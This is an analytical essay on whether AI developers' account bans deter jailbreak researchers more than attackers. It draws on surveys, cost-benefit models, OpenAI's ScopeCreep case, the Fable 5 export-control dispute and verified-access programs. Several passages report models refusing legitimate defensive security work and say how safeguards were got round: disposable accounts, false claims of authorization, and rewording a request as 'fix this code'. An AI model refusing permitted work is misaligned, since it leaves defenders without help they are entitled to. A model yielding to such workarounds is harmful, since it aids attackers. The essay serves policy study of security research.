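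Little is known about how people without an audience fare. CafeF found one user who claimed that OpenAI had rejected an appeal in under an hour with a standard letter. Another user, replying to log4j, claimed to have appealed several times and regained access after about 20 minutes. Neither claim has been verified. The doctoral student and the recruiter tanwe at least got a response from staff by posting on OpenAI's forum.

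### Cases that never become public

These cases are a biased sample, and the reversals are probably the least representative part of it. Suppose a developer suspends 100 people who were testing its models. It reinstates eight of the ten who have large followings and ten of the other 90, so the true reversal rate is 18%. If the press covers all ten well-known people but only nine of the others, one of whom was reinstated, a reader would find nine reversals in 19 cases and conclude that developers reverse about 47% of such bans.

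The public record can also undercount bans. Someone who gets an account back after one email has no grievance to publicise, and a researcher who hopes to stay on good terms with the developer may not mention the ban. Others keep quiet because complaining publicly would reveal to their university or clients that they had broken a contract.

Justified bans are missing from the record too. Someone banned for seeking malware is unlikely to post the prompts, and may claim to have been doing research. The developer could correct a false claim only by discussing a customer's private conversations in public. Readers therefore tend to hear only from the user, who chooses which prompts and emails to show.

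## Evidence that the risk of a ban changes what gets studied

Even a complete list of suspended researchers would omit those who avoided tests that could get them banned. If a university team drops its study for this reason, there is no ban, appeal or paper to record the decision. If the team tests milder requests instead, readers of its paper can't tell what it would otherwise have tested.

A research team that drops a study may not know exactly why it did so. Perhaps the terms of service worried the team, but a student also left and the grant was running out. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, a 2017 paper by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, noted that in software security, even the researcher can find it hard to untangle the reasons for skipping a test. Companies have taken advantage of the missing evidence. When security researchers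 wanted an exemption from a US copyright law, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that they had shown very little proof that anyone was declining to do good-faith testing.

Researchers can sometimes measure a chilling effect from outside if they have counts of the behaviour before and after an alarming event with a known date. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, did this with Wikipedia after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* he reports clear evidence that the threat of surveillance changed how people used the encyclopedia. A similar study could count jailbreak papers on Claude before and after Anthropic's policy first named jailbreaking in 2024, but nobody seems to have tried it. Any change would be hard to attribute to the clause, because Anthropic also released stronger models in those years, the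 field grew, and open-weight alternatives improved.

### Where to look for missing work

Surveys are one of the four kinds of evidence researchers have mostly relied on. They can estimate how common the fear of a ban is if the people who answer resemble those who don't. The results also depend heavily on the question. For example, a team that switched to milder prompts would truthfully say no if asked whether it had ever abandoned a project, but yes if asked whether it had changed one.

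Interviews are better at showing how worry about a ban led to a decision, because the interviewer can ask what else influenced it. They can't show how common such decisions are, particularly if the interviewer looked for people who had been in trouble.

A third approach is to ask companies for permission to test their products and then record how they respond. This measures what the companies do and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But a researcher who gets no answer may go ahead anyway, so a low rate of permission doesn't prove that anyone gave up a study.

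Published papers also show which models researchers tested. A shift from closed to open-weight models would be consistent with fear of a ban, but researchers also choose open-weight models because they are cheap, private or easy to inspect, and papers usually don't include the reason for the choice.

### What AI researchers reported in 2024

The most direct evidence about AI is more than two years old. For their safe harbor proposal, Longpre and colleagues summarised informal discussions among themselves and other people who test AI models. They reported that many researchers wait for someone else to go first, then copy the scope of that work. If so, a single ban can discourage people who have never met the banned researcher, but a well-known lab that publishes a jailbreak and keeps its account may reassure just as many.

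They also described researchers choosing to study less important risks because they didn't know how companies or colleagues would react. A researcher might test only text when images would be more disturbing, or avoid testing what a model does with tools. This would leave gaps in the research where the possible harm is greatest. Others finished their work but shared it only with close contacts, which made the results harder to reproduce and delayed public knowledge of the most sensitive flaws.

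Some of the confusion had little to do with bans. People disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, which kinds of red teaming were acceptable, and whether to release the prompts. A researcher who holds back a working jailbreak may be afraid of the developer or may think publishing it would be irresponsible.

Longpre and colleagues give no counts, so we can't tell how many people had changed a project. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who decided against doing safety research, which would tend to hide those most strongly deterred. But they were collecting experiences to support a proposal, and colleagues with a grievance may have been more eager to talk. The themes are good evidence that the worry existed in early 2024, but only weak evidence of how much it mattered.

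No survey or interview study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how far terms of service deter AI researchers, although a small or very recent one could easily have escaped notice. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) comes fairly close, with a survey that asked ordinary chatbot users why they had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused. Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and the wish for specific information were each given by 13% or 14% of users. The second motive resembles a researcher's. But these people had already tried a jailbreak, so their answers can't show who had stayed away for fear of losing an account.

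### Surveys of security researchers

Software security has better data because its researchers have argued with companies about legal threats for decades. In 2016, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, surveyed 414 security researchers and 285 technology providers. *2016 Vulnerability Management & Disclosure* (NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group, 2016) reports that 60% of the researchers worried about legal action if they disclosed a flaw. Yet 92% took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company and usually gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. If both percentages refer to the same group of researchers, at least 52% took part in coordinated disclosure despite worrying about legal action.

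Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* quotes the group's report as saying that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se" but may lead researchers to depart from their usual choices about disclosure. For example, someone who would normally write to the company might post the flaw anonymously instead. The 60% figure comes from a question about what might happen after disclosure, so it doesn't measure the share of researchers who decided not to look for flaws.

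Gamero-Garrido and colleagues surveyed vulnerability researchers about why they had chosen not to study a target. They invited 1,369 people from public mailing lists on software vulnerabilities, and 110 of those who answered both did such research and completed enough of the survey to count. Each respondent used a slider to show agreement or disagreement with five possible reasons. One was concern about legal challenges. The other four were ordinary obstacles, such as an unpopular product or a lack of computing equipment, and provided a comparison.

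More than 38% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target. Strong agreement was about one and a half times as common for legal concerns as for the ordinary obstacles, a statistically significant difference. The answers about legal concerns were also more polarised, so an average would be misleading. Legal risk seems to have mattered a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others.

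About half of the respondents said they had feared legal action over their work. Of these, 53% said the fear had stopped or changed a project, or roughly a quarter of all respondents. In their comments, more than 15 people described dropping research on such targets. One had destroyed their notes and worked on something else, and another had kept a vulnerability secret for ten years. Companies or copyright owners had threatened 22% of the respondents with legal action, though only two people had been sued.

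These answers aren't entirely consistent. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that concerns about it had deterred them from a target. They may have avoided the risk early enough that they never felt afraid, or read the questions carelessly.

The low response rate matters more, since only 8% of the people invited ended up in the final sample. If researchers who had avoided a target for legal reasons were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be about 23% instead of 38%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they had left the field, it would be about 55%. Even 23% would mean that a lot of research was not done.

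In contrast, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a newer pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, found evidence that people persist despite threats. Half of the respondents had received at least one legal threat, but most did not retract or change their work in response. However, people usually get threats over work they have already started or published, when they have a finding to defend. The university team has to decide before it sends any prompts, when it has little to lose by giving up.

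### What researchers say they gave up

*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) is the largest interview study. Park and Thomas spoke to 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in the UK or the US, who described 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals, such as lawyers, who support researchers in trouble. The interviews totalled 54 hours and took place between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of such research.

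Some of the researchers had abandoned projects, kept findings to themselves or avoided whole areas of research. One told the interviewers, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others carried on despite the risk. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) summarise the study in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* and single out what they call stockpiling, in which a researcher finds a vulnerability and is too frightened to report it. The flaw stays unfixed, and the researcher becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal or buy it. One researcher had turned down an offer large enough to move an entire family to a better neighbourhood.

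Interviewees mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, including the better-known US and UK anti-hacking laws. They said that essential work often risks breaching the terms of service of the systems they study. This is the study's most useful finding for AI, because it shows that a contract clause can worry researchers even when nobody is threatening prosecution. Interviewees also found that a threat can be expensive and disruptive even if its legal basis is doubtful and the company never follows through.

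The study can't show how common any of this is. Park recruited through a public call for people with experience of legal risk, including good experiences and cases where nothing came of it, so people who had never thought about the law had little reason to reply. Pisaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is qualitative and that the cases can't be compared quantitatively.

Researchers also hold back for reasons other than the risk of a ban. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* covers an interview study in which security researchers described rules they had set for themselves. Some wanted to reduce legal risk, while others wanted to protect third parties or their own reputations. If the university team removes its most dangerous requests because it has nowhere safe to store the replies, the removal reflects good judgment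 rather than a chilling effect.

### Asking 75 companies for permission

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested how companies respond when researchers ask for permission first. They recruited four established security researchers, two academic and two independent, to email 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking each for permission to test a particular product. About half of the requests mentioned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that restricts bypassing technical protections. If a company didn't answer, three of the four researchers followed up with a registered letter to its legal department.

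Finding the four researchers was difficult. Three others agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with regularly and that funded some of their projects. They also had little to gain, since a company that refused might make it harder to test its product later. This is a small piece of evidence, but it comes from people's actual behaviour, and the two feared a damaged relationship rather than a lawsuit.

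Only 36 companies replied. The researchers excluded six because the exchange broke down, usually over a request for a phone call. They also excluded 16 that never replied, because nobody could confirm that the researchers' request had arrived. That left 53 companies.

| Outcome | Academics' requests | Independents' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Permission granted | 13 | 2 |
| No definite answer | 7 | 3 |
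| Refused | 5 | 0 |
| No reply | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 33 | 20 |

The academics got permission from 39% of the companies they asked, and the independents from 10%. The difference is statistically significant, but affiliation may not explain all of it. Fifteen of the companies the academics asked had a public policy on reporting vulnerabilities, compared with three of those the independents asked. Companies with such a policy seemed somewhat more willing to agree. With only two researchers of each kind, individual reputations could also have made a difference.

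Permission often came with conditions. Of the 15 companies that agreed, 12 wanted advance warning of any findings, four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a confidentiality agreement. One approval took eight months. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that the target's consent removes most of the legal risk but may let the target steer the research.

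### How much carries over to AI

A researcher who tests a smart speaker can buy one and take it apart at home. The maker typically learns about the work when the researcher reports or publishes it, and must then threaten a lawsuit to interfere. An AI developer receives every prompt as the researcher sends it and can close the account the same day. AI researchers may therefore feel the fear that security researchers associate with disclosure much earlier, while they are still collecting data.

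The percentages don't transfer to AI researchers because Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked about legal challenges, while the university team mainly has to worry about losing access. A ban is much more likely than a lawsuit but usually does less harm, so the share of AI researchers who are deterred could be higher or lower than the 38% in the software survey. The legal situation has also changed since 2017. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, though its policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account.

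People in both fields probably respond in similar ways: some in each have described dropping a topic, narrowing it, or keeping the results among friends. Belonging to a university also seems likely to help in both, since connections already seemed to help people get into AI companies' access programs. But those companies now receive far more requests than a maker of smart speakers would, and they have dedicated programs to handle them, so the 2017 approval rates are a poor guide to a team's chances with OpenAI today.

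Ignorance of the terms may protect research in both fields, because a clause can't deter somebody who doesn't know about it. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* observes that many academics don't consider legal risk, or assume that the ethics board has dealt with it. Davidson and colleagues note that people tend not to read terms of service. Researchers who don't know the terms can still lose their accounts for breaking them.

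### The move to open-weight models

In 2026 several security professionals said they were turning to open-weight models, including the GLM series from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French report from July, describes researchers leaving American models they found too locked down. Most of these people were complaining about refusals, although the shift looks like what fear of a ban would produce.

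The best-documented example involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, whose systems were broken into in July 2026 by an agent built with OpenAI's technology. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that Hugging Face wanted to analyse data from the attack, but leading US models declined because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Nothing in the report suggests that Hugging Face feared losing its accounts. OpenAI later brought the company into its trusted access program to help it improve its defences.

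Matt Brown, a security consultant, gave a similar reason during the complaints about log4j's ban in October. According to IBTimes UK, he suggested that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and in other models. He used GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in an internet-connected gas monitor on his propane tank. Brown may also have wanted to avoid a ban like log4j's, but he cited the restrictions he had run into.

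Refusals are also much easier to measure. *The safety penalty*, a blog post by the security research group Cisco Talos, advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse their requests. A security team could do that in an afternoon from its own logs, but it has no comparable record of the requests its staff considered but didn't send.

If Brown left because Claude wouldn't help him examine a device, fewer refusals would bring him back, but a promise never to close his account wouldn't. The university team expects refusals, which are part of its data, and would benefit from a promise to leave its account alone even if the safeguards stayed the same.

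An open-weight model can be a substitute for a defender like Brown, who wanted to know about a gas monitor and could find out using GLM. For a jailbreak researcher, switching to one often means doing a different study, because a team can't find out whether ChatGPT's safeguards work by jailbreaking GLM.

The 2026 accounts are therefore fairly good evidence that refusals drive away people who use models as security tools, but weak evidence that bans deter people from testing the models themselves. However, refused prompts may count towards a suspension, so a user who notices many refusals may reasonably start to worry about losing the account.

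The closest evidence of such a shift in jailbreak research still comes from Longpre and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that, in their experience, most of the work concentrated on Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Llama appealed to researchers partly because they could test it without risking an account ban. But serious testing can also require a fixed version of a model, access to its internal calculations, or a copy from before its safety training, which developers of closed models rarely provide, so even someone with no fear of a ban could have reason to choose Llama. Many researchers chose ChatGPT despite the risk because it was powerful, easy to reach through the API and used by millions of people.

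### Jailbreak papers keep appearing

Researchers keep publishing jailbreaks of closed models, and one would expect much less of this work if the terms of service were stopping it. Longpre and colleagues cite many examples from 2023 and early 2024 and call OpenAI's enforcement often lax, although many researchers were hesitant to test its models.

Published studies refute the strongest version of the claim, that circumvention clauses have ended independent jailbreak research. They also suggest that many researchers kept their accounts, or at least didn't lose them in time to stop the paper.

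Growth in the number of published studies is much weaker evidence against a partial deterrent effect than against a total one. Suppose 300 teams want to test closed models one year and the terms deter 40% of them, so 180 go ahead. The next year 600 teams want to, and the terms deter half, so 300 go ahead. The number of studies has risen by two thirds even though deterrence has worsened, and a reader who only counted papers would conclude that the problem was going away.

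A count of jailbreak papers would also have to separate tests of live commercial products from other work, or it would overstate how much testing of those products goes on without permission. For example, *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks against AI agents, states that the work involved no unauthorized interaction with deployed systems and used isolated or simulated environments for harmful outputs. That may be ordinary caution to prevent an agent from carrying out a real attack.

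Researchers who publish may also have different reasons for going ahead. Some have permission, and others have probably never read the terms. Others know the risk and can tolerate it, perhaps because they have tenure, a second account or a friend at the company. Only this last group shows who is willing to take the risk. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found a similar mixture among respondents who had feared legal action. Although 31% disagreed that such concerns had put them off a target, 55% agreed, so some researchers can be deterred even though others go ahead.

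Lax enforcement is a better objection, because a threat that companies rarely carry out should deter fewer people as they learn that it is empty. OpenAI's enforcement may have been lax in early 2024, but a researcher deciding today can't safely rely on how it behaved two years ago. It is also less clear that lax enforcement is still the norm, since Anthropic's bans, though not necessarily its bans of researchers, have risen about tenfold since late 2024. Lax enforcement can also be unpredictable, and a lab that needs its account for other projects may not want to risk losing it.

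If bans have little effect on research, independent researchers should test closed models about as often as tenured professors with similar skills and budgets, and published studies should cover dangerous subjects as readily as mild ones. Nobody seems to have checked this, although the papers are public and list their authors' affiliations. Universities may also have useful records, because ethics boards and legal departments see some proposals before researchers withdraw or soften them. Counting the jailbreak proposals that changed after a lawyer read the developer's terms would capture some of the work that never reached a paper, though only from people who asked for advice.

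## The argument that bans deter researchers more than attackers

A rule that scares off some researchers might still be worthwhile if it scared off more attackers. Critics of the rules against jailbreaking think that bans do the reverse, for these reasons:

1. A ban deters people who have something to lose and whom the developer can identify.
2. Good-faith researchers work from accounts in their own names and publish what they find.
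3. Attackers work from disposable accounts and keep quiet about the flaws they find.
4. A ban on jailbreaking therefore removes the reports and leaves the attacks.

Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that unless developers protect researchers' accounts, the risk of a ban may discourage people acting in good faith from investigating flaws that malicious users exploit. Their argument doesn't depend on attackers having disposable accounts, and the blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses that they describe would presumably slow some attackers too. Klyman and colleagues add that companies don't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists asks Congress to support independent testing, on the grounds that nobody should take a company's word that malicious actors can't use its models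 to write malware. Pisaniello and colleagues describe a similar paradox in criminal law, where statutes against malicious hacking push good-faith researchers to abandon their work.

Losing a report does harm only if it would have led to a repair, and it matters most when the developer would otherwise have missed the flaw. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that an unreported flaw stays dangerous because the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack a researcher found, so a malicious person can still discover and exploit it. They accept that secrecy can slow attackers, and object mainly to relying on it. A published jailbreak can also help attackers until the developer repairs the flaw, which is the reason for coordinated disclosure.

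### Comparing the benefit with the expected cost

Suppose a person goes ahead when the benefit, b, is greater than p × c, where p is the chance of a ban and c is the loss the ban would cause them. The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary.

A university researcher expects a benefit of 10 from a jailbreak paper. She puts the chance of a ban at 0.3 and the loss from one at 50, because she needs the account for other projects. Her expected loss is 15, so she drops the study. An attacker also expects a benefit of 10. His chance of a ban is 0.6, but he would lose only 2, the trouble of opening another account. His expected loss is 1.2, so he goes ahead.

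These figures favour the developer because they are based on the assumption that it is twice as likely to catch the attacker as the researcher. The researcher could be more likely to be caught if the developer counts strikes, since a large study collects them faster.

The attacker would go ahead even if a ban were certain, since he would lose 2 and gain 10. At a 0.6 chance of a ban, he would stop only if he stood to lose more than about 17. Better detection alone can't deter him, but it can easily make matters worse for the researcher. If her chance of a ban also rose from 0.3 to 0.6, her expected loss would double to 30. She would do the study if the chance fell from 0.3 to below 0.2, or if her loss from a ban fell from 50 to below about 33. A developer might reduce her loss that far by suspending only her research account and leaving her other projects alone.

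This comparison counts only what each person expects to gain. Even if the study would be worth 200 to the product's users, the researcher weighs only her own gain of 10 against the ban. The attacker likewise ignores the harm to his victims. The comparison can therefore predict who stops, but not whether stopping them is good for everyone else.

The deterrent effect also depends on what people believe about the risk. A researcher who has never read the terms behaves as if the risk were zero. Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for AI researchers, although surveys in software security suggest that fear of legal action stops some work.

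### Attackers with disposable accounts

The claim that attackers lose little from a ban is easier to support with a real case. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who used ChatGPT to develop Windows malware. The actor signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. The finished malware was in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a tool that displays an aiming mark in video games.

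A ban would have done this actor almost no harm, because it would have closed an account they had already left. They did spend a little time and effort setting up every account, whether or not OpenAI noticed it. If the malware took 20 conversations, each from a new account, and the effort of setting up each account is scored at 0.2, the total would be 4, still well below a benefit of 10.

Attackers can also shift the harm of a ban onto others by using compromised accounts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers found material hackers had accidentally exposed online. Some of the hackers appeared to be using compromised corporate AI accounts. If a developer bans such an account, the company that owns it loses access, and the hacker only has to find another.

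Neither source shows how common these methods are, and OpenAI can describe only the people it catches. The ScopeCreep actor used disposable accounts, but OpenAI still detected the operation and attributes this to its large-scale monitoring for cyber abuse.

### Interrupted attacks and intelligence

A ban can be useful even if it deters nobody. In the example, the attacker goes ahead despite a 60% chance of being caught. If the ban always comes before he gets what he wants, 60% of such attempts fail. This weakens the conclusion that the rule leaves the attacks in place, because comparing what researchers and attackers stand to lose predicts only that the attempts will continue.

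But an attacker who loses only 2 per ban will probably try again. If every attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, he needs 2.5 attempts on average. He is banned 1.5 times on average, loses 3, and still comes out ahead by 7. Bans would then delay a persistent attacker without stopping him, which helps if the developer uses the time to warn victims or improve its safeguards.

OpenAI used what it learned about ScopeCreep to get the fake gaming tool taken down, working with the company that hosted it. It concluded that it had the chance to disrupt the operation in what looked like its early stages because the actor had used ChatGPT. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, but OpenAI saw no evidence of wide distribution.

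Most of that benefit came from monitoring and the takedown. Banning accounts that the actor had already abandoned probably added little. Anthropic also relies on monitoring and, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), keeps customer data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model to research and mitigate jailbreaks. A developer can do all this and still leave a researcher's account open once it knows who she is and what she is doing.

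Bans can also deprive developers of information about attackers. Cisco Talos, whose parent company sells security products, reports that state-sponsored actors banned from leading hosted models moved their research to models on their own machines. The developers could then no longer watch them. If the replacement model is weaker, the ban may still slow the attack. But an attacker can switch models more easily than a jailbreak researcher, because the attacker needs only working code.

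### Casual misusers

Many people who misuse a model probably don't have spare accounts. For example, a man who wants help getting into his former partner's email might have only one account, with a paid subscription and years of conversations he wants to keep. If he values access to the email at 2 and his account at 10, a 0.3 chance of a ban gives him an expected loss of 3, which is more than he would gain, so he gives up.

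He is a counterexample to the third premise, because he means harm but has something to lose. The premise can still be true of professional criminals. Some amateurs take precautions too. xAI alleges, for example, that Terry Harwood opened several Grok accounts under false identities.

Casual misusers may become more dangerous as models improve. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that people who have ability without skill are often outsiders who aren't bound by professional norms. Doctors, for example, know how to poison people, but they also learn an ethical code during their long training. Someone who learns the same thing from a chatbot hasn't had that training, so the risk of losing an account may be one of the few things deterring them.

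Comparing researchers only with determined attackers makes bans look worse than they are, because it leaves out casual misusers. Suppose a ban deters 1,000 casual misusers, each of whom would have done 1 unit of harm, and 40 studies, each worth 20 units to the public. The ban prevents 1,000 units of harm and loses 800 units of research, so it is worth having, with a net benefit of 200. If the developer could save half the studies without allowing more misuse, the net benefit would rise to 600. Deterring casual misusers is therefore a good reason to have a ban, but it gives little reason to apply the ban to researchers whom the developer can recognise.

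### Making accounts harder to replace

Developers can also make attackers care more about being banned. If a company checks every customer's identity and refuses to readmit anyone it has banned, replacing an account might cost the attacker 20 instead of 2. His expected cost would rise from 1.2 to 12, and he would stop. Developers can therefore weaken the third premise, because it depends partly on how easily they let people open accounts.

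If the check raised the set-up cost to 1 per account, someone working like the ScopeCreep actor would spend 20 on 20 accounts, twice the expected benefit. They could use fewer accounts, but each would then contain more of the project, and a monitor would be more likely to recognise it.

The same check makes a ban worse for researchers. The university researcher could previously have replaced a lost account with some effort, but now the ban would apply to her by name, perhaps for years. If that doubled her loss from a ban to 100, her expected loss would be 30 and she would be even less likely to do the study. Identity checks help researchers only if the developer also uses them to make a ban less likely, for example by recording that it has approved the work.

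Identity checks also can't do much about stolen accounts, whose owners may have already passed the check, and they have no effect on an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model. But they would make the third premise less true of people who depend on a hosted model and can't easily steal or buy access, who may still be a large group.

### Exceptions and false claims

A developer could accept all three premises and still refuse to exempt researchers. A rule without exceptions is easier to enforce, because a moderator only has to decide whether someone tried to bypass a safeguard, not why. This matters to a company like Anthropic, which bans millions of accounts.

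However, Anthropic and OpenAI both allow exceptions to their rules, so they already expect to judge some people's purposes. The advance review or appeals that Longpre and colleagues propose would let a developer keep its automated enforcement and limit the expensive work of judging purposes to people who ask. Simplicity is therefore a better reason to detect violations automatically than to refuse every request for an exception.

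A research exception would also attract liars. Cisco's researchers found that hackers often got past a model's refusal simply by claiming to have authorization. Some said they were taking part in ethical hacking competitions. This casts doubt on whether a developer can recognise real researchers, but it doesn't contradict the second premise, since real researchers may still use their own names. An article in CTech, a technology news site, says that developers can't take such claims at face value, but that ignoring context entirely creates an imbalance, because attackers can turn to open models while companies and professional security teams are more likely to stay with commercial ones.

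Under the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose, researchers would keep their protection only if they reported flaws promptly, avoided harming users and kept the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A person who wants to exploit a flaw has little reason to report it, so lying about being a researcher wouldn't protect him for long. These conditions work reasonably well when the possible harm is small, but badly for a request that could contribute to a pandemic, because the attacker would have what he wanted before anyone judged his conduct. He might also report a minor flaw as cover while he exploited a worse one.

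The argument is much stronger as a case for exceptions than as a case against bans. None of the replies above is a good reason to ban a researcher who works under her own name, stores harmful output safely and reports what she finds, though they are good reasons to ban other people and to require evidence beyond her word before a dangerous test.

### The Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026 much the same dispute broke out over a government order. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners only. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

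Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties, read the researchers' paper. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work.

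On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Techzine reported that Anthropic was preparing identity checks, presumably to comply with the controls.

According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, claimed that Anthropic had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was too narrow to justify a withdrawal. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* gives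 both accounts and cites reports that the White House was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, as saying that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." It also reports criticism from Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup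 Embroidery, who thought that statements in the letter contradicted each other and pointed out that most defenders couldn't get Mythos's cyber capabilities anyway.

Anthropic's later tests supported the signatories on one important point. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a single vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including several less capable ones. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so outsiders with the report could check it.

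The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that defenders now had to work around the new safeguards, while adversaries had carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. She gave no data on what attackers did while the controls were in place, so her claim that the controls didn't slow them rests on her expert judgment.

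Unlike a ban under the terms of service, the order took the model away from people who had broken no rule. Most of the objectors also wanted to use Fable 5 as a security tool, not to test its safeguards. But the episode may have given jailbreak researchers another reason not to report what they find. Amazon's researchers found a bypass, their company told senior officials, and three days after the model's release nobody could use it. A researcher who needs Fable 5 for other work might now hesitate to report a similar flaw, even if Anthropic promised never to close her account.

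## Prior authorization and verified-access programs

Researchers who worry about a ban can ask for permission before they start, but joining one of the best-known access programs doesn't authorize a jailbreak study. Those programs serve people such as penetration testers, who want a model's help breaking into a client's network with the client's consent. Jailbreak researchers need permission to try to bypass the model's own safeguards.

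Verified-access programs give vetted users a model with relaxed safeguards in a named field, such as cybersecurity. A team studying jailbreaks instead needs prior authorization, which is the developer's permission, given before the test, to do something its usage policy otherwise forbids.

### How OpenAI's cyber program grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for the program with the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The user might want to fix the flaws or exploit them. Because the request reads the same either way, OpenAI decided to check the person instead. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could ask to enroll a whole team, and researchers who wanted still more permissive models could express interest in an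 invite-only tier. OpenAI hoped that very few people would need to join.

In April, OpenAI added a more permissive model after some partners complained that earlier ones sometimes refused dual-use questions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers would get it first. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity." Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle that access should scale with trust, validation and safeguards, which is hard to follow without favouring some defenders over others. In May, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber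 only to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. A freelancer who finds flaws in power companies' software probably wouldn't qualify.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still running into high refusal rates in August. That month OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its suite of security products. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests before they reach GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time, but the model can still refuse because OpenAI trained it to. Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

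OpenAI measured how often each option completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing authentication or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, so Blue makes almost no difference for the most sensitive work. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. If all 200 of the university team's requests were of this kind, the team could expect about three answers from the ordinary model, four under Blue and 190 from GPT-5.6-Cyber, all without jailbreaking. However, OpenAI designed the test, and a completed request isn't necessarily a good answer. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks this is partly because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

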